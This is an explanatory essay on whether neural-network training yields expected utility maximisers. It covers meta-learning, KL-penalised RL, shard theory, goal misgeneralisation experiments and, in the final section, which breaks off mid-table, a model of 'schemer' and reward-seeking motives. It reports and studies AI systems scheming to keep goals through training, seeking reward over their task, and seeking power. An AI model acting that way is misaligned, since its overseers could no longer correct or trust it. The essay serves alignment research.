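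For the prediction tasks, the researchers showed the same observations to the trained network and to the exact Bayes-optimal predictor. They measured the gap between the two sets of probabilities by KL divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For the bandits, they compared rewards, because several policies can be optimal. By the end of training, the networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from the optimum. Ten training runs with different starting parameters diverged early, then all approached the same behaviour.

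Mikulik and colleagues also compared the trained network with the Bayes-optimal agent internally. They trained a small extra network to translate the memory states of one into those of the other, and checked whether the translated states led to the same outputs. Translation from the trained network to the Bayes-optimal agent worked well, but the reverse sometimes failed. To predict a biased coin, the Bayes-optimal agent needs to store only the number of heads and tails so far, so heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave it in the same state. The trained network may store the two sequences as different states, and the Bayes-optimal agent's state doesn't contain the information needed to choose between them. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that this explains the failures, since nothing in training rewards a compact memory.

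The match between memory states is weaker evidence than it sounds. In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had states that translated well, probably because a large random network retains some information about all its inputs. The match in outputs is more informative, but it concerns how the networks store what they have observed and doesn't show that they are maximisers in the mechanistic sense.

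This early work used tiny tasks and networks with at most 256 units per layer. Nobody can compute the exact optimum for writing software or running a company, so the same comparison isn't possible there. Some later researchers altered the training to see what other kinds of agent it could produce. Others asked what any agent with a good score must contain, even if its policy is some way from the optimum.

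### Other objectives have other optima

The derivation gives a maximiser of expected return only if training rewards the network for its return. Pretraining a language model minimises a prediction loss instead. Suppose 70 per cent of writers answer a certain question one way and 30 per cent answer it another way. A model that gives the more common answer probability *q* has an average loss of

−0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*)

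which is lowest at *q* = 0.7. The best predictor is calibrated, so events to which it gives a probability of 70 per cent happen 70 per cent of the time. Anyone who generates text by sampling from this model will get the less common answer in 30 per cent of cases, even if it is always the worse one. The model's probabilities minimise expected loss, but its sampled answers don't maximise the quality of the answer or anything else about it.

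Ortega and colleagues derive the general version for a mixture of tasks. The best predictor averages the predictions suited to each task, weighted by the probability of that task given the observations so far. A language model similarly has to infer the kind of document from the text so far.

A network can also learn by imitating experts who know which task they are doing. In the bandit example, the expert pulls B when B pays 0.7 and A when it doesn't. Until the network has tried B, the two kinds of task are equally likely, so the best imitation pulls each arm half the time. This is an old method called Thompson sampling. It earns about 5.7 in the example, slightly less than the Bayes-optimal policy's 5.8, because it often pulls A once or twice before trying B.

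Reinforcement learning on language models often has a further complication. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which gives the objective

expected reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model, β sets the strength of the penalty, and the KL divergence is the average of log(π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)) over the answers *a* that the new policy gives. To find the optimum, define a policy

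π\*(*a*) = π₀(*a*) exp(*r*(*a*)/β) / *Z*

where *r* is the reward and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for *r*(*a*) and substituting it into the objective gives

β log *Z* − β × KL(π‖π\*)

The term β log *Z* doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the best policy.

Suppose the starting model gives a worse answer with probability 0.9 and a better one with probability 0.1, the rewards are 0 and 1 respectively, and β is 0.5. The weights are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74, so the best policy gives the better answer only about 45 per cent of the time. This policy scores 0.25 on the objective, compared with 0.10 for the unchanged model and −0.15 for always giving the better answer, where the penalty outweighs the reward. The worse answer is still the more probable one under the best policy, so a user who always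 took the most probable answer would always get the worse one.

Expected utility theory doesn't allow a strict preference for a mixture like this. If an agent gives the better answer with probability *q*, its expected utility is *q* × *u*(better) + (1 − *q*) × *u*(worse), a weighted average that can't exceed the larger of the two utilities. A maximiser may toss a coin when it is indifferent, but it would accept either answer for certain just as readily. The penalised objective ranks the 45 per cent mixture strictly above both certain answers, and no utility function over the answers can produce that ranking. The theory would fit only if the outcomes were redescribed, as in the Allais case.

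The departure gets smaller as developers weaken the penalty. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives the better answer more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Someone who expects convergence can reasonably argue that heavy training with a weak penalty would leave very little randomness.

### Training for sensitivity to risk

An agent's attitude to risk depends on its training environment as well as the score. A Bayes-optimal agent is neutral about risk in its return, so it is indifferent between zero for certain and an even gamble between +1 and −1. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) trained risk-averse and risk-seeking agents by letting the environment respond to the network's own value estimates. At each step, a program drew several possible next states. It favoured the states the network valued least to make an agent risk-averse, and those the network valued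 most to make an agent risk-seeking.

In the simplest version of their model, the environment multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(κ*V*), where *V* is the value the network gives that outcome, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. With κ = −1, the even gamble turns out well only 12 per cent of the time in training, so the network learns to value it at −0.76.

An expected utility maximiser can be averse to risk, because its utility function can rise more and more slowly as reward increases. This agent, however, violates the independence axiom, which expected utility theory requires. It prefers a sure loss of 0.75 to the gamble, but it prefers a half chance of the gamble to a half chance of that loss, with nothing otherwise in either case. The same formula values the half chance of the gamble at −0.46 and the half chance of the loss at −0.51.

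Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained agents to respond to unfamiliar situations, detected by disagreement among several separately trained networks. An agent became cautious or bold in such situations depending on the rewards they had brought in training. A cautious agent may avoid a box with unknown contents, and still avoid it after the payments for two of the colours inside are swapped. No single set of probabilities for the contents explains both choices.

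They made these changes deliberately, and ordinary meta-training doesn't include them. But an environment could respond to a network's expectations without being designed to. One of their examples is a second agent that anticipates the network's plans and helps them succeed.

### What good performance requires

Strictly speaking, the optimality argument applies only to the best possible policy. More recent theorems show what an agent's policy must contain if the agent does nearly as well as possible on a range of tasks. The agent's shortfall from the best achievable score is called regret.

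Levine explains a 2024 theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that keep doing well when someone changes how their environment works. A thermostat is not such an agent, because if someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will cool a room that is already cold. An agent that coped with every such change would need to know what causes what, and the theorem shows how to recover this knowledge from its choices.

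For example, suppose a doctor knows that treatment Y cures half of all patients. Treatment X works only on patients with a certain gene. An experimenter varies the proportion of patients with the gene, tells the doctor the proportion, and finds that the doctor switches from Y to X at 62.5 per cent. If the doctor cares only about cures, the two treatments must cure equal proportions of patients at that point, so 0.625 × *x* = 0.5, where *x* is the proportion of patients with the gene whom X cures. The doctor's choices therefore imply that X cures 80 per cent of patients with the gene. Richens and Everitt repeat this method to recover a whole causal model, with an error that shrinks to zero as the agent's regret does.

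Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, kept the environment the same and varied the goal. Their agent receives a goal with up to *n* steps, such as reaching one place and then another. The theorem assumes that, for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. An observer can then use the agent's choices to estimate *P*, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

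√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

If *P* is 0.5, δ is 0.5 and *n* is 101, the error is at most 0.1. So even an agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate on long goals must have a fairly accurate model of its environment encoded in its policy.

The observer gets the estimate from goals that work like bets. Suppose the agent has to push a door 100 times, and its first move commits it to betting either that the door will open at most *k* times or that it will open more than *k* times. If a competent agent bets on "more than *k*" when *k* is below about 30 and on "at most *k*" when it is higher, the door probably opens on about 30 per cent of pushes.

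Richens and colleagues tested the method on small random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model was accurate on average. The researchers also proved that the theorem doesn't hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because such an agent can be optimal without its choices providing any information about the probabilities.

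Two papers loosen the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to settings with hidden information and randomness. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) assumes only that regret is low on average, and shows that an agent that sees only part of its environment needs the right kind of memory.

Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but an event has an 80 per cent chance of happening after one and a 20 per cent chance after the other. An agent whose memory doesn't separate the histories has to bet the same way after both. Whatever it does, its success rate will be 37.5 per cent below the best achievable rate on average. An agent with lower regret on these bets must therefore remember which history it has been through.

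Nayebi stresses that what an agent must know depends on the tasks it faces. An agent that only bets on whether an event will happen doesn't need to distinguish a 70 per cent chance from a 90 per cent chance, since the right bet is the same in both cases. It does need to tell them apart if it must also choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with various known odds.

### Where the utility function comes from

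None of these theorems yields a utility function. In the example of the two treatments, the observer had to know that the doctor cared only about cures. Suppose instead that the doctor believed X cured every patient with the gene, but disliked its side effects as much as losing an eighth of a cure. At the switching point, 0.625 × 1 − 0.125 is also 0.5, so this doctor would make the same choices. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, an observer can't infer both an agent's goals and its model of the world from its behaviour.

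In the later theorems, the agent takes its goal as an input. Richens and colleagues' method infers the environment from a goal and a policy. They compare it with the older methods of planning, which works out a policy from an environment and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a goal from an environment and a policy.

Richens and colleagues also contrast their result with representation theorems like Leonard Savage's, which derives both utilities and probabilities from an agent's preferences. Such a theorem may apply even to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing. They assume only that the agent is competent, without any axioms of rationality, so their conclusion is about what the agent has learned and doesn't determine its values.

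For any one goal, an agent with low regret comes close to maximising expected utility, because its probability of success is the expected value of a utility function that is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Given a different goal, the same agent will maximise a different function, like a taxi driver who knows the city well and goes wherever the passenger asks. A single utility function, "success at the current goal", would describe the agent's behaviour across all its goals, but we couldn't use it to predict what the agent would do without one.

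These results support part of the case for convergence. They show that an agent can't be good at a wide range of long tasks without encoding a lot of general knowledge about how its actions affect the world, which a maximiser would also need. But Richens and colleagues caution that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

### Finite networks, imperfect training and new situations

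Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training finds the best policy. The network must be able to represent that policy, which is much easier in a bandit problem than in most real tasks. With two arms that either pay or don't, there are about a trillion possible histories of 20 pulls. The Bayes-optimal agent needs to remember only the number of successes and failures on each arm, and there are fewer than 11,000 combinations of these counts. Few real tasks have histories that can be summarised so compactly, and in the worst case the number of different responses a network has to learn grows exponentially with the length of the task.

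A network too small to represent the optimal policy can only approximate it. The approximation may be a collection of rules that work well in common situations, rather than the optimal policy for a slightly different utility function. Shard theorists go further and argue that we can learn little about the policies training produces by studying optimal ones.

Even a large enough network may not find the optimum. In the bandit example, a network that starts always choosing A early in training gets a steady 5.0 and never sees B's reward, so it gets no evidence that a better policy exists. Ortega and colleagues address this by making the network's actions random at first and gradually reducing the randomness. Training also provides little pressure to fix mistakes in rare tasks. If a task makes up one episode in 10,000, a network that gets no return on it lowers its average return by less than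 a thousandth of a point.

The average score depends only on histories that occur in training. Suppose that after training, arm A suddenly starts to pay 0.2, which didn't happen in any training task. A network could switch to B, keep pulling A or alternate between them and still have the best possible policy for its training tasks. Networks do often behave sensibly in new situations. In the episodes that Mikulik and colleagues show, networks trained on 20 steps still performed well when run for 30. Training on more varied tasks also leaves fewer situations uncovered. But behaviour in the situations that remain uncovered depends on how the network generalises, which the derivation doesn't address. The same is true of goals. In the video game, going to the coin and going right earned the same score during training, so they were equally Bayes-optimal.

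## The view that training builds context-dependent habits instead of one goal

Critics of convergence often reason from the effect of a single training step rather than from the best possible policy. A step of reinforcement learning makes the actions that led to a reward more likely in similar situations. Repeated steps could leave a network with many habits, each tied to the situations that produced it, and no goal that ranks outcomes the same way in every situation.

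### One step of training

Suppose developers train a cleaning robot in two kinds of room. In kitchens it earns a point for each piece of rubbish it puts in the bin, and in workshops a point for each tool it hangs on the rack. The simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, lets the robot take an action *a* in a situation *s*, records the reward *R*, and then changes the network's parameters *w*:

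*w* ← *w* + η*R*∇log π(*a* | *s*)

π(*a* | *s*) is the probability the policy gave to the action, and ∇log π(*a* | *s*) is the direction of change that makes the action more probable. The reward multiplies this change, so a large reward makes the action much more likely next time, a reward of zero changes nothing, and a negative reward makes the action less likely.

Suppose the robot sees a banana skin and has a 20 per cent chance of picking it up. For simplicity, let a single parameter *w* set this chance to 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)), and let η be 1. If the robot picks up the skin and earns one point, the chance rises to 36 per cent. Earning two points would raise it to 55 per cent instead, and losing one point would lower it to 10 per cent.

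In a real network, the update reaches every parameter that affected the probability of the action, including those that helped recognise the skin and move the arm. The reward is a number outside the network, and the network need not receive it as an input. The update uses only the reward for what the robot did, so if the robot never presses a button that would give it 100 points, those points never enter the formula.

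Developers generally use refinements of this method. They may subtract the expected reward from the actual reward, so that only better-than-expected actions become more likely, or limit how far the policy can move in one step. With these refinements, the reward still scales each update to the policy.

Someone who expects convergence can point to the average step. Since ∇log π equals ∇π/π, averaging the update over the actions the robot might take gives

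Σ π(*a* | *s*) × *R*(*a*) × ∇log π(*a* | *s*) = Σ *R*(*a*) × ∇π(*a* | *s*)

which is the gradient of the expected reward. So training does climb towards higher expected reward, and it does this by reinforcing one action at a time. Both descriptions are correct, and neither settles what the network itself comes to pursue.

### Why reward might not become the goal

AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that policy-gradient training shapes an agent without making reward its main goal. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward over finishing its task when it can have only one. A cleaning robot of this kind would leave rubbish on the floor if it could get reward by pressing a button instead.

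When the robot earns a point in a kitchen, its network is processing banana skins and bins, so the update mostly strengthens its responses to them. Turner thinks that a thought such as "this will bring me reward" can become a motive if it was already guiding the action, but the reward doesn't create the thought automatically. Suppose the robot later learns that pressing the button would change its parameters. If by then it cares about clearing up rubbish, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train it to press buttons instead. Turner suspects that people avoid stimulating their own reward systems for the same reason. Someone who loves dogs, for example, doesn't want to become someone who cares only about the stimulation.

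Turner argues that training selects for anything that always goes with reward as strongly as it selects for wanting reward. This is a reply to the objection that selecting agents for high reward should select agents that want reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, the agents that earn the most reward are also the ones that reach red objects. The coin game has this structure, because going right and going to the coin earned the same score.

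Turner has since revised parts of the argument. He first wrote that reward strengthens computations the network already performs, and later in 2022 he added that it can also build new ones. He also withdrew his claim that networks start reinforcement learning without any concept of reward, because language models have already learned the concept from text. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously.

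Even if Turner is right, a trained network could still be an expected utility maximiser. The cleaning robot, for instance, might maximise the expected number of pieces of rubbish in bins rather than expected points. Shard theory offers a further argument against the network having a single utility function.

### How shards could pull in different directions

Turner developed shard theory with Quintin Pope, another AI safety researcher. DragonGod's *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023) summarises its two main claims: values are context-dependent influences on decisions, called shards, and reinforcement strengthens or weakens them. A shard is most active in contexts similar to those where training reinforced it.

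In the cleaning robot, rewards in kitchens would build up a rubbish shard, and rewards in workshops would build up a tool shard. The two would probably share some parts of the network, such as those that control the gripper. Each would also be somewhat active in the other room, since workshops contain rubbish too and a kitchen drawer can look like a toolbox.

Shard theory doesn't fix a formula for combining shards, but a simple one shows what can happen. Suppose the robot gives each option a score by adding up the pieces of rubbish it will clear and the tools it will put away, with these weights:

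| Where the robot decides | Weight on each piece of rubbish | Weight on each tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kitchen | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Workshop | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The robot has limited battery charge for the day. In the kitchen, it will spend charge clearing one extra piece of rubbish even if this means leaving two tools lying around later, because 1.0 is more than 2 × 0.4. In the workshop, it will hang up one extra tool even if this means leaving three pieces of rubbish, because 1.0 is more than 3 × 0.3. After making both decisions, it has cleared two fewer pieces of rubbish and put away one fewer tool than if it had made neither.

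If the robot cares only about rubbish and tools, this strategy is dominated. No fixed pair of weights fits both decisions, because the first requires a piece of rubbish to be worth more than two tools and the second requires a tool to be worth more than three pieces of rubbish.

Whether training removes the conflict depends on how the developers divide the training into episodes. If each episode takes place in one room, a trade-off between rooms never affects the reward, so no update corrects the conflict. If an episode lasts a whole day and the points from both rooms count towards one total, the robot loses three points from the two decisions together. Gradient descent will then tend to bring the two exchange rates closer together.

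Dependence on context isn't enough to rule out a utility function. If both weights doubled in kitchens, the robot would still make the same choices there. Only a change in the *relative* strength of the shards from one context to another could rule one out.

Turner doesn't think an agent made of shards must waste resources in this way. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* quotes him describing utility as a measuring stick that is useful in certain situations. Someone who cares about dogs and diamonds might put both on a common scale when planning a budget, to avoid wasting resources that could have brought more of either. Doing so doesn't mean they use that scale for every decision.

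### DragonGod on "strong coherence"

DragonGod's two posts extend this account from reinforcement learning to any process that builds intelligent systems by search, including natural selection. They argue against "strong coherence". Informally, a strongly coherent system has final goals that never change. More formally, its decisions are well described as approximately maximising the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states of the world. This is close to the predictive sense of an expected utility maximiser, but it also requires the function to stay fixed.

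DragonGod suggests that strong coherence is unnatural for intelligent systems in our universe. On this view, they carry out the kinds of computation that were associated with good performance in the past. Fear, play, friendship and love helped the ancestors of today's mammals to survive and reproduce, but mammals seem to value them for their own sake. DragonGod takes this as strong evidence against fixed goals and significant evidence for shard theory.

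The fact that mammals don't pursue reproductive success as such is better evidence against that particular goal than against their consistently pursuing something else. An animal that valued play, friendship and love for their own sake could still trade them off at constant rates and maximise the expected total.

The second post, *Is “Strong Coherence” Anti-Natural?* (2023), gives the argument two premises. The first is that the processes that build intelligent systems give them changeable, context-dependent values. The second is that, after training, systems with such values would not modify themselves to have fixed goals. DragonGod concludes that further training or scaling would not make these systems strongly coherent.

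DragonGod's *Contra “Strong Coherence”* calls its claims "low confidence speculation" and asks for evidence that could test them. It asks which environments and training objectives select for coherence, how strongly they do so, and why animals and large language models aren't strongly coherent already. It also asks for demonstrations that systems become more coherent with longer training or greater scale, and proposes examining the internal workings of capable game-playing agents such as AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system.

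One commenter questioned whether language models are incoherent, arguing that a model trained only to predict text doesn't undermine in one context what it does in another. Its objective is very broad and concerns only its next output, so it may look incoherent to someone expecting a simple, distant goal. The commenter expected reinforcement learning to produce narrower goals.

Another commenter took a middle position, suggesting that capable agents may well be goal-directed, with shards guiding their decisions, and that their shards may come to interfere with each other less. Such agents could resolve the conflicts they notice among their values and still have no reason to become utility maximisers in all situations. DragonGod liked the comment but hesitated to call these agents goal-directed, because shards and a single utility function lead to very different predictions, especially in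 extreme situations.

DragonGod did not think this made AI safe, since a system can seek power without being a maximiser. According to the 2022 post, power-seeking systems may also be more profitable and better at spreading. The cleaning robot's two shards conflict over rubbish and tools, but a bigger battery and a key to every room would help both. However, according to the first 2023 post, the usual arguments for power-seeking need rethinking if they assume fixed goals. An agent made of shards might seek power in some contexts and ignore it in others, which would make it harder to predict but not harmless.

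### What evolution shows

Turner and DragonGod both use evolution to argue against convergence. One claim this comparison supports is that selecting for something doesn't always produce agents that pursue it. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, but people use contraception and adopt children. Turner needs only this one counterexample to show that selecting for reward doesn't guarantee an agent that seeks reward.

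The second claim, which DragonGod made in the 2022 post, is that selection for general capability needn't produce expected utility maximisers of any kind. Humans are the main example, and many violate independence by making the Allais choices. The evidence that individual people violate transitivity is less clear. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsider the data from a classic 1969 paper by the psychologist Amos Tversky and argue that unambiguous evidence is lacking. Someone whose answers vary from day to day can produce a cycle without having circular preferences.

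Training also differs from evolution in ways that could matter. Natural selection acts on genes, which build a brain that then does most of its learning during life, while gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters directly and so can correct a decision rule much more precisely. Turner's examples use a closer comparison, between training and how a brain learns from its rewards. This comparison suggests that reinforcement can produce many values in one agent. It can't show how consistent those values would become in a trained network, because people differ from networks in so many other ways.

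Experiments on the nematode worm *C. elegans* suggest that an animal can be consistent in some choices and inconsistent in others. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that, at certain doses, worms preferred the smell of trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. Consistent rankings that differed between worms could have produced this cycle in the group's choices, but the researchers ruled that out. By contrast, *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* found that the same species chooses food as if it maximised utility, in a test covering both the kinds and amounts of food.

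The cycle appeared at doses the researchers had searched for, whereas worms regularly choose food. This difference fits Bales's suggestion that agents become more consistent in situations they are likely to meet, but two experiments on different tasks can't establish it.

### When circular choices are the best choices

Serving a single goal well can also lead an animal to make choices that look circular. *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) showed that this can happen when the options an animal doesn't choose may still help it later. For example, having a food source to fall back on protects the animal against a run of bad luck. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) reported similar results for an animal that maximises its long-run rate of food intake.

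One of their examples has three foods. At each time step, each food may disappear if it is present or come back if it is absent.

| Food | Energy | Steps needed to eat it | Chance of disappearing per step | Chance of returning per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 6 | 50% | 1% |
| B | 2 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 50% | 1% |

We can work out the best policy if we assume that eating a food doesn't use it up, that foods come and go while the animal eats, and that the animal waits one step when no food is there. Under this policy, the animal gains about 0.681 units of energy per step in the long run, so each step is worth that much. The value of a choice is the energy it brings, minus 0.681 for each step it takes, plus the value of the foods that may be there afterwards.

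| Foods present | Value of choosing A | Value of choosing B | Value of choosing C | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 0.96 | 0.89 | – | A |
| B and C | – | 0.85 | 0.72 | B |
| A and C | 0.97 | – | 1.01 | C |
| A, B and C | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.01 | B |

The animal takes A over B, B over C, and C over A. It takes C over A even though A has the larger immediate gain, 5 − 6 × 0.681 = 0.914 against 1 − 0.681 = 0.319. C takes a single step, after which A and C each have an even chance of still being there, and this adds about 0.69 to the value of choosing C. If the animal spends six steps on A, each food has only a 3 per cent chance of being there at the end, so together they add less than 0.06.

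The choices in the last row of the table violate another familiar principle. The animal takes A when only A and B are available, but takes B when C is added. Trimmer (2013), in *Optimal behaviour can violate the principle of regularity*, had already shown that the best behaviour can change in this way. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* gives the example of a small property developer who renovates one house at a time. Houses take different amounts of time to renovate, so a third house on the market can change which of the first two is the better purchase.

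A defender of expected utility theory can reply that the animal doesn't violate transitivity. When A is present, choosing C means getting one unit of energy now and an even chance that A will still be there. When the other food is B, choosing C has different consequences. If we describe the options by their full consequences, the animal always follows a single ranking based on long-run energy.

*State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (2004) makes a similar argument about the animal's condition. An option's value depends partly on the chooser's state, so a hungry animal and a well-fed one may rank the same foods differently without being inconsistent.

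This reply avoids the empty exercise of redescribing outcomes to fit choices already seen, because the model specifies the animal's goal in advance. It also weakens the quick argument that context-dependent choices are evidence of shards, because the animal's choices depend heavily on context even though it maximises one fixed quantity. Similarly, a robot that treats rubbish as urgent in kitchens and unimportant in workshops may still have a single goal, since rubbish in a kitchen may attract mice.

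The animal and the cleaning robot differ in whether another policy would have served them better. No other policy would bring the animal more energy in the long run. The robot could have both cleared more rubbish and put away more tools, so its choices fit a single utility function only if a tool's value depends on the room where the robot made its decision.

Evolution also can't select for performance in environments that animals haven't yet encountered. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, point out that selection depends on how well a rule performs, and several rules may perform equally well where they evolved. Animals that follow such a rule may do badly somewhere new. An animal that always ate C before A would miss out on A if moved to a place where A vanished immediately. It would be following a habit that used to maximise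 energy, which is how shard theorists describe trained agents in general.

### Could many habits add up to one goal?

A commenter on DragonGod's 2022 post argued that shards are not by themselves evidence against convergence. Different influences at different times can add up to coherent behaviour, and training might well reinforce a habit of checking whether decisions waste resources. The cleaning robot could learn to compare its plans for the two rooms before using any charge. It would still be made of shards, but it might behave as if it were maximising expected utility. The commenter concluded that shard theorists still have to answer the arguments for coherence directly.

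DragonGod answered a similar objection in the comments on *Is “Strong Coherence” Anti-Natural?* by saying that shards have no fixed weights, even within a group of shards that cooperate. If this remained true however long training lasted, no single function would describe the agent. But the claim that it would remain true is a prediction about training. Rewards that depend on several contexts at once push against it, as in the robot's whole-day episodes, and shard theory doesn't say how far that push would go. (Whether shards would merge after training, through the agent's own efforts, is a separate matter.)

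Another reply to the shard view is that some reinforcement learning algorithms provably approach the best policy, whatever habits the agent starts with. One of these, value iteration, keeps a table with a value for every state and repeatedly updates each entry:

*V*(*s*) ← max over actions *a* of [*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ*V*(*s*′)]

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the state that follows, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. This version leaves out chance. A large reward raises the value of the states that lead directly to it, then of the states that lead to those, and eventually of every state from which the agent could reach it. In Turner's example, there is an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world, and after enough updates the best policy is to travel there and take it.

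Turner points out that people don't do this. An algorithm that learns from experience is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the agent explores enough to find the rewards, and an agent that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself. He concludes that the theorems don't apply to real agents "even a little". That conclusion is too strong for systems that learn in simulations or by attempting mathematical problems, where a failed attempt does little harm and a system can make millions of them. Networks trained on small bandit problems came very close to the optimum.

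A larger difficulty is that the standard proofs assume a table with a separate entry for each state. Developers use neural networks because no table could hold all the situations a capable system encounters. Updating a network's parameters for one situation also changes what it does in others, and nobody has proved a comparable guarantee for the large networks behind today's most capable systems.

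The choice of algorithm also matters. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* describes a dispute between Turner and the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued that many reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise reward. Branwen's examples include AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, which searches through possible moves before it acts. Turner has since limited his essay to policy-gradient methods without a model of the environment, in which the agent learns what to do without calculating the consequences. He suggests that the most important factor is probably how much of an agent's computation consists of search when it chooses an action.

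Turner used to defend reasoning from optimal policies. In an online exchange, a critic objected that the best policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and require infinite computing power. The critic compared optimal policies stored in tables to a cheat sheet, which can look like skill only in very simple cases. Turner replied that studying the optimum was a simpler first step, after which researchers could ask which conclusions carry over to imperfect agents.

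He later wrote that the critic had been "very right" and that ignoring the point had made his work much less useful. He still thinks his theorems about power-seeking are informative about agents that plan with their own utility function. To apply them to a trained network, a researcher would need evidence that the network plans this way, and a high reward in training doesn't provide that evidence.

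## The view that training leaves the goal open

A network that scores well in training may be pursuing what its designers wanted, something that always occurred alongside it, or the score itself. It may also have learned a long list of tricks and be pursuing no particular goal. Where these possibilities lead to the same actions, they earn the same reward, so reward alone can't determine which one the network learns. People who hold this view make no general prediction about whether gradient descent produces expected utility maximisers, because they think it depends on whatever else makes a network more likely to learn one motive than another.

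### The coin experiment

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using the game with the coin at the right-hand end of every level. The agent sees only the screen and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The researchers trained it for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, which a program generated so that the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a few.

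*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent kept its skill at dodging obstacles but used it for a different goal, which the paper calls goal misgeneralisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same experiment to explain the term.

An agent running to the right will hit some coins by accident, so its success rate has to be compared with a baseline. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 per cent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

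When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. So a developer who knows which two goals training fails to distinguish can usually add examples that separate them, but this is harder when nobody has thought of the second goal.

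The researchers also examined the network's value estimates. Like many reinforcement learning systems, it had an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is coming and helps to compute the updates during training. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, with no discernible difference when a coin was in view. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent walked through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there, leaving the positions its critic valued most. This is evidence against the interpretation that its goal was to reach the wall. The network scored situations but didn't choose its moves by those scores, whereas a maximiser in the mechanistic sense would.

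In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. In training, the agent would have earned the same reward whether it was pursuing the colour or the shape. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity, where two goals produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere.

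Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to find one coloured shape in a maze, or first one and then another. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some in colours and shapes it had never seen. They gave each object a single score, fitted to some of an agent's choices. Using these scores, they correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs.

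This is some evidence for convergence, because training didn't require the agents to rank these objects consistently. The ranking is noisy, since a higher score only makes a choice more likely, so the agents fit the predictive sense better than the as-if sense. The ranking also covers only choices between objects in small mazes.

The agents' preferences depended on details that the reward left out. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues had found in their maze. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second, even when the second rewarded something else. If the two goals shared a colour or a shape, reversing the order of the stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably.

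### The behavioural selection model

The coin agent had no concept of reward, but a language model has one and can form the goal of scoring well. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed the behavioural selection model, which also covers motives of this kind. It treats a network as a collection of cognitive patterns, computations that influence the network's behaviour. Training strengthens some patterns and weakens others. Mallen and Shlegeris use the model to identify which patterns lead to actions in training that cause those same patterns to have influence after deployment.

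Mallen and Shlegeris answer with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. For a coding agent, the main chain looks like this:

code that passes the tests → high reward → an update that strengthens the pattern → influence in deployment → long-term power

A pattern can aim at any point along the chain and still produce code that passes the tests. Three kinds of motive are therefore fully fit, meaning that no other motive would be more likely to be selected.

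| Kind of motive | What it aims for | Why it leads to code that passes the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or something close to it, such as being deployed | Passing earns reward |
| Schemer | A long-term goal that needs power after training | Reward keeps the motive in place until it can act |
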